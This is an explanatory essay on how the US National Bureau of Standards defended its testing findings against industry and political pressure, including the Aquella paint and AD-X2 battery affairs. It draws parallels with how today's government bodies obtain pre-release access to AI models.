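# Political independence of government testing laboratories when their findings displease industry

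## What is a government testing body, and what would make it independent?

A government testing body is a public organisation that measures how a product or system performs. Governments use these bodies to check the goods they buy, supply regulators with evidence and settle technical disputes between private laboratories. Many of these bodies cannot ban a product or punish its maker. A published result can still cost a company sales or embarrass a minister, and companies and ministers have sometimes tried to suppress the result or remove the people who produced it.

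The US National Bureau of Standards (the Bureau) went through several such disputes. Congress founded it in 1901 and renamed it the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. It opened with a staff of twelve, and according to the encyclopedia article *National Bureau of Standards*, the Treasury secretary appointed five scientists and industrialists to report to him each year on its work. The Bureau's disputes were about who could order a test, who could read the result and who could dismiss the director. All of these questions have come up again with artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 governments have also set up bodies to test AI models, and the American one is part of NIST.

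### Measuring, testing and regulating

For a car battery, setting a measurement standard means defining the volt and keeping a reference against which a factory can check its voltmeters. Testing means using a voltmeter checked this way to find out whether a particular battery performs as its seller claims or a purchasing contract requires. Regulating means deciding the legal consequences, such as whether the seller must withdraw an advertisement.

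The 1901 Act, reprinted in the National Bureau of Standards' *The Availability to the Public of the Research and Testing Facilities* (1937), gave the Bureau custody of the national standards and the job of testing measuring apparatus. The Bureau could also determine the properties of materials when science or industry badly needed the data and could not get them accurately enough elsewhere. Other agencies handled regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policed misleading advertising and the Post Office Department pursued mail fraud; each could ask the Bureau for a measurement and then bring its own case. Not every country or industry divides the work this way. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and also sets safety standards.

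"Standard" can also mean a written list of what a product must do. The Bureau helped write such specifications for federal purchasing, and most of its tests for the government checked whether goods delivered under contract met them.

The split has political consequences because a test of one maker's battery may hurt that maker, whereas an accurate voltmeter gives no battery maker an advantage over another. If a regulator acts on the test, the maker gets a hearing and perhaps an appeal. If a testing body only publishes the result, the maker may have no formal way to contest the measurement, and has good reason to complain to a politician instead.

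### Who could ask for a test, and who owned the report

In 1952, product testing for government purchasers and regulators took about 1 percent of the National Bureau of Standards' budget, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter in a history of the Bureau. Work for regulators, chiefly the FTC and the Post Office, took $25,000, or a twentieth of 1 percent, which implies a total budget of around $50 million. Yet this testing led to the worst crisis in the Bureau's history, over AD-X2, a powder whose promoters said it revived dead batteries.

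The National Bureau of Standards' rule was to test a proprietary product (a branded one, whose maker stands to gain or lose by the result) only at the request of another government agency that was a regulator or prospective buyer. Companies and private citizens could send in instruments for calibration, but the Bureau referred them to commercial laboratories for ordinary product tests. Under the policy issued with its fee schedule, the Bureau also refused trivial tests, repeats of earlier work, tests of secret processes or their products, and tests whose real purpose was advertising (National Bureau of Standards, 1949).

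The main exception was the referee test. When private laboratories could not agree on how to measure something, on the results or on what the results meant, the Bureau could decide. The 1937 rules required all parties to agree in writing, beforehand, to accept and abide by its report, so a company that had signed could hardly claim afterwards that the Bureau was the wrong judge. By 1949 the problem also had to be of national interest, and the disputing groups had to pay the cost.

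A test report belonged to whoever had requested the test, whether the FTC or a private customer who paid a fee. Only the requester received the result and could decide who else would see it. The Bureau also insisted that a result applied only to the specimen tested, not to others of the same lot or type, and it forbade any use of its findings or name in advertising.

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS) gave the public general advice. Allen Astin, its director from 1951 to 1969, explained the practice to a Senate committee in 1953, in testimony that the NIST chapter reproduces. Testing often produced useful knowledge about a whole class of goods, and the Bureau published it in cheap pamphlets that avoided brand names. It named brands only with the makers' consent, as in its tables of how well building materials absorb sound, and even there it gave no overall verdict on any item. The Bureau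 avoided naming brands partly because people read its own name as a recommendation. In guidance to manufacturers, it objected to prominent display of its name on products because this "clearly implies NBS's endorsement". Naming products had also caused it trouble.

### Three complaints that any published result invites

If a laboratory reports that a named product fails, the maker can say it was treated unfairly and attack the result. If the laboratory reports that a named product works, competitors can say that the government has given a rival an advantage. If it condemns a whole class of goods without naming products, each maker can say that its own product is different and the finding doesn't cover it. The NIST chapter describes all three objections and reports that some makers used the last one.

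Every way of publishing draws at least one of these complaints. Leaving out brand names avoids the first two but invites the third. Testing every competing product in the same way would answer the charge of favouritism, but it is slow and expensive. Lyman Briggs, the Bureau's director during the Second World War, acknowledged the problem in 1945, after a report on a waterproofing paint called Aquella had leaked into print. He wrote that rival makers could object "with some justification" unless the Bureau published similar reports on their paints, and that doing so would be very difficult. Accuracy does not offer much protection either, since nobody in the Aquella affair disputed the Bureau's measurements.

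### Seven controls

Independence here means that a laboratory can choose tests, reach conclusions and publish them without an interested party deciding the outcome. A laboratory can have much independence in one respect and almost none in another, so the controls an outsider might hold are best considered separately.

One part of independence is the choice of what to test. The Bureau's control over this was mostly limited to declining requests, which it reserved the right to do temporarily or permanently. Under its own rules, it could not start testing a branded product because it thought the public ought to know.

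Control of *method* covers how the laboratory runs the test, how long the test lasts and who is in the room. The Bureau ordinarily kept visitors away from its most precise measurements, saying that they distracted the staff. The rule also kept customers from hovering over the work, although the Bureau let them watch referee tests.

*Conclusions* are separate from method, because an interested party can leave an experiment alone and still apply pressure over how the result is worded. The referee agreement addressed this by requiring the parties to accept the findings before anyone knew what they were.

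The Bureau had little independence in publishing its findings. Other agencies owned its reports, and it answered to a political superior, the secretary of commerce. In 1946 that secretary, Henry Wallace, retracted a letter in which the Bureau's director had corrected magazine claims about Aquella, after the governor of Georgia took up the cause of would-be distributors.

The Bureau's scientists had more job security than its director. By 1937 they entered through competitive civil service examinations, and their posts became permanent after a satisfactory probationary year. Astin, as director, lost his job for a time over the AD-X2 affair.

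Under a 1932 amendment to the Bureau's founding Act, private customers paid the full cost of a test. The fee went to the Treasury, not the Bureau, so the Bureau earned nothing by keeping a client happy.

Finally, independence depends on *access to the thing tested*. This hardly matters for most consumer goods, but it did for one Bureau programme. Between 1938 and 1959 the Bureau published a series of reports on materials for low-cost housing, the same reports in which it printed brand names by consent. Manufacturers supplied the samples voluntarily, so a maker who feared a poor result could send nothing.

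### Where the pressure comes from

A tested company, an elected official and a security agency tend to use different controls. The company can withhold samples or information, dispute the method and ask for changes to the report, but it cannot dismiss anyone at the laboratory. Elected officials and the ministers they appoint can dismiss staff, cut the budget or change the laboratory's purpose. The Aquella letter shows how companies and officials can combine their influence. The distributors had no authority over the Bureau, so a governor made their case to a secretary who did.

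Security agencies may want to keep a result secret even if they do not dispute it. They can also skew a laboratory's priorities by funding a large share of its work. According to a history of the Bureau on NIST's website, a review committee found that military work had unbalanced the basic programmes and recommended much larger direct appropriations to correct this. A remedy for one kind of pressure may do nothing about another. For example, giving a director secure tenure would not oblige a company to hand over a sample, nor would a generous budget get a report declassified.

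### Today's AI testing bodies

AI testing bodies examine frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one has had three names. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 (ARI, 2025, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*) that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it stayed within NIST. By 12 October 2026 it was called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency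 officials to move to White House*). The likely reason is a September 2026 order in which President Trump told all agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Like the Bureau, the US centre measures and does not regulate. Its legal footing is weaker, because Congress created the Bureau by statute, while in June 2026 a House committee was still working on a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its purposes are also more mixed. A federal regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, commits NIST to "an impartial position with respect to any commercial product", but the focus areas that the centre's chief of staff listed in a presentation for NIST (2026) included supporting the adoption of American AI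 at home and abroad. That goal gives the laboratory's superiors a reason to dislike a bad result for an American model, though it need not corrupt the test.

### The battery and the unreleased model

A testing laboratory can buy a battery or a battery additive over the counter, as anyone can. The maker does not know which package will be tested and cannot take it back once the results look bad. A laboratory cannot buy an unreleased AI model this way. The model consists of very large files of numbers, called weights, which the company keeps on computers it controls. A tester can study the model only if the company hands over the files or opens a connection to them.

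Waiting until the product goes on sale would solve the problem for a battery additive, where early buyers lose only a few dollars. But pre-deployment testing of a frontier model is meant to find dangerous abilities while the company can still hold the model back or add safeguards, so waiting would defeat much of its purpose.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the closest equivalent to a product that a laboratory can buy in a shop. The Chinese company Z.ai released one called GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) named the product and reported that its safeguards and security were mixed. But it came out 22 days after the release, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but only about level overall with GPT-5.2, which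 OpenAI had released the previous December. On that estimate, the best model a laboratory could freely download was about half a year behind what companies were already selling, and further behind what they had not yet released.

For those unreleased models the testers rely on voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and may lawfully refuse or withdraw. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's tasks. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encouraged, but did not require, developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release; the period in earlier drafts was 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

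The Bureau's housing reports are the nearest precedent, since there too the makers chose whether to submit anything. But unlike a brick or an acoustic tile, a model can change after testing, because the company can keep training it. That strengthens the old complaint that "my product is different," because the company can say that the version in the report is not the version on sale, and outsiders may have no way to check. The Bureau's 1949 policy avoided such difficulties by excluding anything made by a secret process. Today that rule would exclude most frontier models, because their developers do not fully disclose how they make them.

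## How did the Bureau of Standards handle unwelcome results before 1950?

The Bureau's first large test of a new consumer technology depended on manufacturers' voluntary participation, as did its later housing reports. In June 1921, at a conference in New York, the Bureau asked a group of American radio manufacturers to submit receiving sets for examination. The Department of Agriculture had requested the work because it was broadcasting crop, market and weather reports by radio and wanted to know how well the available sets performed.

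Radio buyers had little information for judging quality. In *Testing Radio Receiving Sets*, an article for the trade magazine *The Radio Dealer*, the engineer Weiler (1922) described $20 sets that picked up nearby stations quite well and $250 sets that did not look proportionately better built. He thought the confusion made buyers suspicious of every set on sale. He wanted a testing service that would issue certificates simple enough for inexperienced buyers to compare makes.

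### Twenty-seven radio sets under code numbers

The Bureau reported on 27 radio sets in three papers in 1923, but it did not give buyers that comparison. *Tests of Radio Receiving Sets, I* (Preston and Harmon, 1923), issued in March as Letter Circular 90, covered five sets from four makers, which were most of the sets of their type on the market in 1921. *Tests of Radio Receiving Sets, II* (Preston, Walls and Harmon, 1923), issued in May as Letter Circular 93, covered nine crystal sets from nine makers. A crystal set picks out the sound signal with a piece of mineral, usually galena. *Tests of Radio Receiving Sets, III* (Preston, Walls and Harmon, 1923), issued in September as Letter Circular 102, covered thirteen sets that used electron tubes instead. None of the reports named a manufacturer or model, and each set was identified by an arbitrary number, such as 1922-W.

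The staff first checked that a set was working, then inspected its wiring, materials and workmanship. To measure sensitivity, they applied a given voltage to the antenna and recorded how strongly the headphones responded. Selectivity was the set's ability to separate signals of different frequencies. They also measured the range of frequencies each set could receive, using an antenna with known electrical properties, so the first two reports could compare the measured range with the one the maker claimed. For the vibration test, they fixed the set to a machine that imitated the shocks of transport, then looked for damage. Finally, they operated the set as its maker specified and noted how easy it was to adjust and whether the adjustments held.

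The inspectors found many faults that makers would not have wanted published. Preston and Harmon judged some moulded parts of set 1922-W to be of "rather doubtful strength" and expected the set to wear badly and stand up poorly to shocks. Its wires seemed to run at random, often very close together. In the September report, Preston and colleagues found that the maker of 1922-I had mislabelled two controls, marking the antenna coil switch "COUPLING" and the actual coupling control "TUNER". The screws on 1922-B were too small to hold its panel properly. Even an experienced user could not connect 1922-L without following a drawing inside the lid. The inspectors also praised some sets, such as the "extremely sturdy" 1922-Z.

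The code numbers probably concealed the sets' identities less well than they appeared to. The reports included circuit diagrams, and for the crystal sets Preston and colleagues gave the dimensions and finish of most of the panels and cabinets. One of the tube sets came in a cabinet that looked rather like a phonograph. A dealer could presumably have identified some of the sets by measuring them. Still, the codes kept brand names out of any newspaper account and gave rivals nothing official to quote in an advertisement.

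Delay also made the results less damaging to manufacturers. The five sets in the first report had reached the Bureau in July 1921, twenty months before publication, and the report acknowledged that some were already obsolete or redesigned. The September report made a similar acknowledgment about its thirteen sets, which dated from early 1922. A manufacturer could reasonably reply that the faults were in an older model. The reports were therefore more useful to buyers as a guide to what to look for than as a judgment of the sets on sale.

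### From testing sets to publishing methods

The Bureau's official history mentions no political attack on the radio tests. NIST's *The Tide of Commerce and Industry (1920–30)* spends about a dozen pages on radio without mentioning the tests or any manufacturer's complaint about them. A complaint may have gone unrecorded, but the history generally includes such conflicts with industry. The same chapter notes that the Bureau's first government specifications for tyres "brought no special joy to the industry" and describes a long disagreement with rubber manufacturers.

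Radio makers had several reasons to tolerate the tests. They had supplied the sets themselves, and the reports presented the work as help in improving their products. The Bureau was also encouraging the public to take up radio. In 1922 it published plans for a crystal set that anyone could build for $10, and newspapers reprinted them widely. According to NIST's *Construction and Operation of a Simple Homemade Radio Receiving Outfit*, some commercial manufacturers copied the Bureau's circuits. The market was also growing so fast that a poor anonymous review probably mattered little. NIST estimates that the number of privately owned sets rose from perhaps 7,000 in 1921 to nearly 10 million in 1928.

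It is less clear when the set tests ended. The Bureau of Standards' list of radio publications, revised in January 1928, has five entries under receiving sets. Four explain how to build or extend a set, and the fifth is a paper on test methods. But the list mostly covers printed papers and journal articles and omits even the three 1923 reports, so it cannot show whether more reports followed.

Workload is the best-supported reason for a move away from testing individual radio sets. According to an undated newspaper item, *Performance Test Methods*, shops in other lines of business had started selling radios and could not tell good sets from bad, so they sent the Bureau far more requests than it could handle. The Bureau wrote rules for the tests but left the testing to a private company, Electrical Testing Laboratories of New York, which worked with the National Retail Dry Goods Association.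 The Bureau kept the right to approve changes to the methods.

This explanation fits the Bureau's other troubles. In June 1922, its partial list of companies that made or distributed receiving equipment named almost 275 firms. NIST reports that the Bureau's staff had fallen from 1,150 in July 1919 to 850 in 1921 because industry paid close to twice as much. The Department of Agriculture had to lend assistants for the radio tests, including Harmon, who co-authored all three reports.

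The Bureau had planned from the start to publish its methods, which is also evidence against the idea that complaints drove it to do so. The March 1923 report announced a paper on "tentative methods" for that July, though the paper, by J. L. Preston and L. C. F. Horle, did not come out until 1924. A notice in the journal of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, *Some methods of testing radio receiving sets* (1924), listed radio manufacturers, testing laboratories and the Department of Agriculture among those who had asked for the work.

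Whatever the motive, the arrangement protected the Bureau. If a private laboratory told a retailers' association that a particular set was bad, its maker would quarrel with the laboratory or the retailers. The Bureau would face only arguments about the method, where it was strongest. But the public got no official comparison of brands. The radio case shows how a laboratory can publish criticism without provoking a dispute when the makers have agreed to the tests and the report does not name them. We cannot tell from this case whether the Bureau would have withstood an attack, since there does not seem to have been one.

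### Results that industry did dispute

The dispute over reclaimed rubber comes closer to a real test of the Bureau's independence. Throughout the 1930s, manufacturers defended the reclaimed rubber, made from scrap, that they were using in growing proportions in tyres. The Bureau's tests gave their claims little support. According to a 1931 circular, reclaimed rubber at 7 cents a pound cost the consumer more for the same wear than new rubber at 20 or even 40 cents. NIST writes that the industry did not admit the Bureau had been right until after the Second World War, when natural rubber was available again.

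The Bureau seems to have held its position for more than a decade without anyone overruling it. It had criticised reclaimed rubber, which many firms used, so no single company could present itself as the victim. Manufacturers could also keep using it, because the finding did not take anything off the market.

The Bureau let other agencies make accusations about medical products, so an angry seller had to face a regulator with legal powers. In the 1920s, sellers marketed radioactive waters and muds as cures. The Bureau stopped certifying these preparations in 1924, which gave sellers one less way to use its name. According to NIST's *The Time of the Great Depression*, the Bureau kept testing them for the Post Office, the FTC and health authorities, and found them all useless.

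### Aquella: a favourable report reaches the seller

The Bureau dropped most of these precautions for the waterproofing paint Aquella. In May and June 1942 Leandro Tomarkin, a Swiss scientist living in New York, visited the Bureau several times to tell its director, Lyman Briggs, about a paint developed by René Hagenauer, a French manufacturer. Builders had supposedly used it on the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications. Tomarkin said he had no financial interest in the paint and asked for a test.

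Under its usual policy, the Bureau would have sent him to a commercial laboratory, because the test needed only routine equipment and there was no dispute to settle. Briggs agreed to the test anyway. NIST thinks the most likely reason is wartime pressure, since the country was putting up buildings in a hurry and needed a cheap way to keep them dry. Briggs later said that government agencies had shown interest and that there were "certain other special reasons", which he did not explain.

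A chemical analysis suggested that Aquella was a mixture of cement and water much like some American products. That summer the staff measured how well it kept water out of two brick walls and two concrete-block walls. Tomarkin and Hagenauer, unlike most customers, helped with the tests. On 7 September the Bureau wrote to Tomarkin that Aquella's performance rated "excellent" and told him to keep the rating confidential.

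The full report followed on 8 December 1942. It rated the two walls with paint on the exposed side as excellent and the two with paint on the other side as good, after a second coat. By then the Bureau knew that Hagenauer was president of the company that had made and supplied the paint. Such tests normally ran over several years of exposure, but these results came from July and August alone. The report did not describe them as preliminary, but it carried a notice forbidding its use in advertising, publication or sales promotion. A few government agencies and Tomarkin received copies.

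The FTC, apparently prompted by this report, asked for later results. After further tests in May 1943, the Bureau lowered its ratings to three walls good, one poor and none excellent, and issued a new report on 4 June 1943. NIST concludes from the surviving records that Tomarkin probably never received the new report. If the FTC had commissioned the extra work, the Bureau's rule on who owned a report would have prevented it from sending him a copy.

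In September 1943 the Modern Waterproofing Paint Company, which now made Aquella, applied to New York City's Board of Standards and Appeals for approval of the paint. Tomarkin appeared on the company's behalf. In January 1944 the board's chairman, Harris Murdock, told Briggs that he had seen the December 1942 report and asked whether the board could quote the report when approving a material.

Briggs replied that publishing quotations would not be in the public interest, since nobody could be sure that the paint on sale was the paint the Bureau had tested. He did not object to city officials using the report in memoranda to one another. He did not mention the later, poorer results, although they were seven months old. On 6 June 1944 the board announced its approval of Aquella in its bulletin, which printed the December 1942 report in full.

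The measurements were not in dispute. The damage arose because the favourable report had gone to a man with every reason to show it to people, while the unfavourable one had gone to an agency that had no need to advertise it. The confidentiality notice made this worse. The board got the early report anyway, but because of the notice, Briggs's reply addressed whether the board might quote the report and not whether it was still right.

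The ownership rule does not fully excuse Briggs, because he disclosed the later results in June 1945, after Murdock sent him the bulletin. He wrote back to Murdock that its account was misleading and copied the letter to the paint's manufacturers, but nothing came of it. He could presumably have disclosed the results, or asked the FTC for permission, in January 1944, before the board gave its approval. NIST calls the missing "preliminary" label an oversight and suggests that sending the final report to the manufacturers and the board might have prevented some of what followed.

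### The director's correction and its retraction

In August 1945 the FTC issued a complaint against the paint company and five people, including Tomarkin, alleging that their claims about Aquella's effectiveness as a waterproofing material were false and misleading. The paint became famous as the case was beginning. *Forbes* praised it in an article called "Dry Cellars" in its 15 December issue, and *Reader's Digest* ran a shortened version in January 1946. Both versions misstated the Bureau's test results.

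Edward Condon had succeeded Briggs as director in November. On 29 December he wrote to *Forbes*, with a copy to *Reader's Digest*, that Aquella had proved no more effective than other products. He added that in tests lasting eight months or more, it had become less effective than some cement paints the laboratory had mixed itself. He promised to send the letter to anyone who asked about the paint, and more than 20,000 people did.

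Condon's letter threatened a promising business, because many people were trying to become distributors of Aquella paint. After Georgia's governor, Ellis Arnall, intervened for those in his state, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace withdrew the letter on 3 June 1946 by writing to the president of Prima Products, which had taken over making the paint.

In his own letter, the secretary went further than a withdrawal and said that the Bureau "stands upon the complete report" of 8 December 1942. He put the government's name behind the summer's favourable results, three years after the Bureau had reported worse ones. He did this by choosing which of two genuine reports counted as the Bureau's position, without needing to dispute a measurement or order a new test.

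The distributors may have had a fair complaint about procedure, since Condon's letter compared one named paint unfavourably with unnamed others. But Condon was correcting errors about the Bureau's own work that had already reached a national readership, and if he had stayed silent, the Bureau's name would have continued to help sell the paint.

The Bureau stopped sending out Condon's letter, a plain statement from its director, and instead sent enquirers an August 1946 summary of the experimental results. Condon kept his post, and NIST describes the episode as an embarrassment that did the Bureau no lasting harm.

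Bureau staff appeared as expert witnesses in the FTC case. On 1 June 1953, nearly eight years after its complaint, the commission ordered the sellers to stop making various claims about the paint. The manufacturers had apparently kept up their advertising claims until then, even though they had known about the Bureau's final report since about mid-1945.

Prima Products appealed the order to the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In *Prima Products, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1954), Judge Medina likened the controversy to a tempest in a teapot. He described Aquella as a paint "of excellent quality" whose buyers had apparently been satisfied. The Bureau had stopped rating any of its test walls excellent more than ten years earlier.

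## Why was the Bureau's director dismissed over AD-X2, and why was he reinstated?

Unlike the sellers of Aquella, who quoted the more favorable set of the Bureau's measurements, Jess Ritchie disputed the Bureau's measurements of AD-X2, the battery powder he sold. By March 1953 his complaint had led the commerce secretary to demand the resignation of the Bureau's director.

Ritchie was a self-taught engineer and former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California. His company, Pioneers, Inc., sold AD-X2 mainly to businesses that depended on batteries. When he put it on the market, the Bureau had already reported, in its Letter Circular 302 of 1931, that battery additives did not materially improve performance. The circular named no brands and so covered them all. The National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against false advertising, had turned it into a pamphlet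 against "battery dopes".

### Ritchie takes his complaint to Congress

In April 1948 Ritchie's consultant Merle Randall, a well-known retired chemistry professor, wrote to George Vinal, who ran the Bureau's battery work, arguing that AD-X2 behaved differently from earlier powders. Vinal considered it a mixture of sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, cheap salts he had seen in many other additives. That December Ritchie appealed to Senator William Knowland, who asked for a test. Condon, the Bureau's director, declined because the ingredients were not new and no regulator or government buyer had requested a test.

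This let Ritchie complain that the government had condemned his product without a trial. In 1950, after Vinal had run his own tests and the FTC had asked for more, Condon tried to answer the complaint by letting the National Better Business Bureau publish the Bureau's unfavourable finding and name AD-X2. The group distributed 50,000 copies. According to NIST, this broke the Bureau's long-standing policy, and it also backfired. *Newsweek* ran a highly favourable article about AD-X2, and Ritchie's sales rose sharply. They fell only after January 1951, when the Bureau published its own unfavourable report on battery additives, Circular 504, again without brand names, dropping from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last.

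On 21 August 1951 Ritchie told his distributors that he wanted a Senate investigation. They wrote to their senators, who forwarded the letters to the Bureau. The Bureau's answers came back by the same route, so Ritchie could see how the staff were thinking. Between July and December, 28 senators and one congressman sent the Bureau 40 letters. NIST describes these letters as following a pattern and enclosing mail from constituents, so Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025) overstates the senators' commitment when it says that 28 of them denounced the Bureau's results.

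Condon left the Bureau at the end of September 1951. A congressional committee had repeatedly questioned him on suspicion of spying but had produced no evidence. His successor, Allen Astin, was a physicist who had worked there since 1930. The Post Office, the FTC, the small business committees of both houses and Senator Richard Nixon soon asked Astin to have AD-X2 tested.

In June 1952 he tried to end the argument by running a test that followed a procedure Ritchie supplied. Half the batteries received AD-X2, and the staff taking the measurements did not know which. A panel that included Ritchie's own people could not tell the treated plates from the untreated ones. Ritchie replied that the Bureau had altered his procedure.

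By then Ritchie had an ally in Blake O'Connor, who worked for the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, which could not write legislation but could hold hearings and publicise complaints. O'Connor arranged further tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 18 December 1952 the committee issued a press release in which Ritchie's consultant Keith Laidler, now also a consultant to the committee, declared that MIT had vindicated the manufacturer. But MIT had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value. The release omitted a team member's comment that he could not link the effects seen in the MIT tests to any benefit in normal use, and newspaper readers learned only that two eminent laboratories disagreed.

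### From the fraud order to the dismissal

The Post Office held a mail fraud hearing in October 1952, at which Astin and seven colleagues testified and Ritchie did not appear. On 24 February 1953 it began returning Ritchie's mail to the senders, marked "Fraudulent", under an order that lasted three days.

Dwight Eisenhower had become president in January, promising a government friendlier to business. His commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, was a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers. Weeks had also been a director of a company that credited Ritchie's people with reviving an old battery after the company had spent $1,300 on a replacement. Weeks and Edward Thye, the small business committee's new chairman, asked the postmaster general to lift the fraud order, and he suspended it.

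Weeks had asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate the Bureau's conduct. Sheaffer, who had run a pen company, worked closely with Ritchie. Astin tried to see Weeks but failed. On 4 March he wrote urging that qualified outside scientists evaluate the battery work. The same day, Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives. Within days, the department's publications chief told his counterpart at the Bureau to burn every copy of Circular 504, but they agreed to impound them instead. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case it disappeared.

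On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. The president could legally dismiss the director at will, so Astin's only protection was custom, since no administration had ever asked a Bureau director to resign. He submitted his resignation on 30 March. The next morning the columnist Drew Pearson broke the story in *The Washington Post* and 300 other newspapers, and that afternoon Weeks defended himself before the Senate committee. Eisenhower accepted the resignation on 1 April, to take effect on 18 April.

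The reasons given for the dismissal changed over the following weeks. Sheaffer had told Astin that Weeks wanted to study and change the Bureau's operations. Weeks told the senators that the Bureau had "not been sufficiently objective". Stars and Stripes (1953) reported that he said he had acted partly because the Bureau had condemned a new battery product without testing it, although it had by then tested AD-X2 many times. On 17 April he said that his differences with Astin were administrative and had "literally nothing to do with scientific evaluations or conclusions".

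The last explanation is hard to accept. Physics Today's *The Astin Case* (1953), which printed the main statements in full, noted that Weeks and his associates had told reporters Astin would have gone even without the dispute, but that Weeks's Senate statement dealt almost exclusively with AD-X2. Weeks may well have wanted his own appointee at the Bureau, as he did elsewhere in the department, but the battery dispute is the only complaint he described in any detail.

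### The case against the Bureau

Weeks had a stronger argument than his critics usually acknowledged. The Bureau could not ban products, but the Post Office treated it as a "Supreme Court" on technical questions of fraud, and the FTC relied on it in much the same way. A small company could therefore lose its advertising and its mail after an unfavorable Bureau finding. The Bureau had also reached its view of additives 17 years before Ritchie asked for an exception, and for a time it declined to examine his product.

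Weeks also complained that the Bureau had worked with people who had an interest in the result, and the Bureau's letters give that complaint considerable support. In June 1948 Vinal asked the National Better Business Bureau whether he should issue a new circular. A year later he told the group that the Bureau tested commercial products only when a government agency asked, but did not mention that he had tested AD-X2 himself that January. He added that if the matter went to the FTC, the Bureau might receive such a request.

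The group complained to the FTC, using a statement from Condon that such additives were worthless. Battery manufacturers, worried about dealers who sold reconditioned batteries cheaply, also pressed the FTC. The commission then asked the Bureau for a test. The Bureau's opinion had thus helped start a case in which the Bureau later served as the expert. In July 1952 one of the Bureau's associate directors wrote to the head of Laidler's university department about Laidler's criticisms. The associate director wrote that Laidler did not object, but contacting a critic's superior still looks like pressure.

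Ritchie also had satisfied customers, many of them firms that ran fleets of vehicles. Weeks's investigators found no complaint from any user. A private laboratory, the United States Testing Company, had run field tests over 362 days, and Weeks thought these made the testimonials credible. He argued that the Bureau should have given weight to "the play of the market place". He believed that the government should have to show substantial harm to the public before using its powers against a product, and that there could be no fraud without an intent to deceive.

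In the June hearings, Thye asked Astin whether something was wrong with the Bureau's test or with a hard-headed businessman who had used the powder for years and kept ordering more.

### The Bureau's answers

Astin replied that a fleet owner who treated every battery could not know how the batteries would have done without the powder. The owner needed to compare them with controls, otherwise identical batteries that got the same care but no AD-X2. Astin said the owner would have real evidence if he treated half his fleet, used both halves in roughly the same way and checked them every month. The instructions on the packet told users to clean the battery, top it up and charge it slowly, all of which can help a weak battery even without the powder.

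Repeat orders did not show that the powder worked, because buyers could see that a treated battery had recovered but not whether it would have recovered anyway. This rebuts Weeks's use of the market as evidence. He also argued that the government should leave a harmless product alone, but that was a question for regulators and Congress, which battery tests could not settle.

The senators also asked why the Bureau had run no field tests. Astin explained that road use adds variables and makes measurement harder, so he would run field tests only after the laboratory had found an effect worth pursuing. Circular 504 also reported an Army field test on 200 batteries that had found no benefit. In *Physics Today*, the historian of science Joseph Martin (2025) describes how each step in the Bureau's reasoning made the result more convincing to scientists but gave sceptical laymen something else to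 dispute. He does not think it was absurd of the senators to ask why none of the powder's many users seemed to have noticed if it did not work. The Bureau's staff had explanations for why customers were satisfied, but Astin would testify only to what he knew for certain.

Astin told the committee that AD-X2's supporters had forced the Bureau to name the product by insisting that the Bureau's general findings did not apply to it. That is a fair account of the 1950 bulletin, though it doesn't excuse Vinal's evasive letter of 1949. Astin was less persuasive about the Bureau's power. When Senator Homer Ferguson suggested that it regulated products through other agencies, Astin granted that its work might "indirectly" look that way. He then compared that work to the invention of the light bulb, which had driven out gas lamps. The comparison is weak because the Bureau's findings could lead the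 government to stop a manufacturer's mail, which an invention does not do.

Ritchie was not as helpless as Weeks made out. Before the 1952 hearing, a Post Office lawyer offered to drop the case if Ritchie gave up mail orders, which brought in less than 1 percent of his business. Ritchie refused and then did not attend the hearing, giving up his best opportunity to cross-examine the Bureau's scientists. The hearing examiner later found that he had defaulted deliberately.

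Even if Weeks was right about the Bureau's conduct, his remedy did not fit the problem. The letter about Laidler went out while Astin was director, but Vinal and Condon, who had both since left, wrote the letters to the National Better Business Bureau. A rule on contacts with outside groups would have dealt with the favouritism, and Astin had already asked for an independent review. Weeks arranged the review only after he had removed Astin and withdrawn the publications.

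### Protest and a reprieve

Bureau employees found two dozen carnations at the front gates on the morning of 3 April, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. As many as 400 employees threatened to resign. On the day the news broke, the physicist Wheeler Loomis had telephoned Enrico Fermi, president of the American Physical Society, to ask whether the society could respond. Other scientific bodies responded sooner. The Federation of American Scientists issued a protest on 4 April. Four days later the American Institute of Physics sent Weeks a telegram warning that people believed he had acted for "political or arbitrary reasons", and that this belief would make it harder to recruit scientists into government.

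Weeks partly relented on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. He let Astin stay until a committee had finished studying the Bureau, but ruled out keeping him permanently and offered him another government post afterwards. Physicists continued to object, and on 1 May the American Physical Society's council approved a statement that scientists must not shade their conclusions under political pressure, as APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) recounts.

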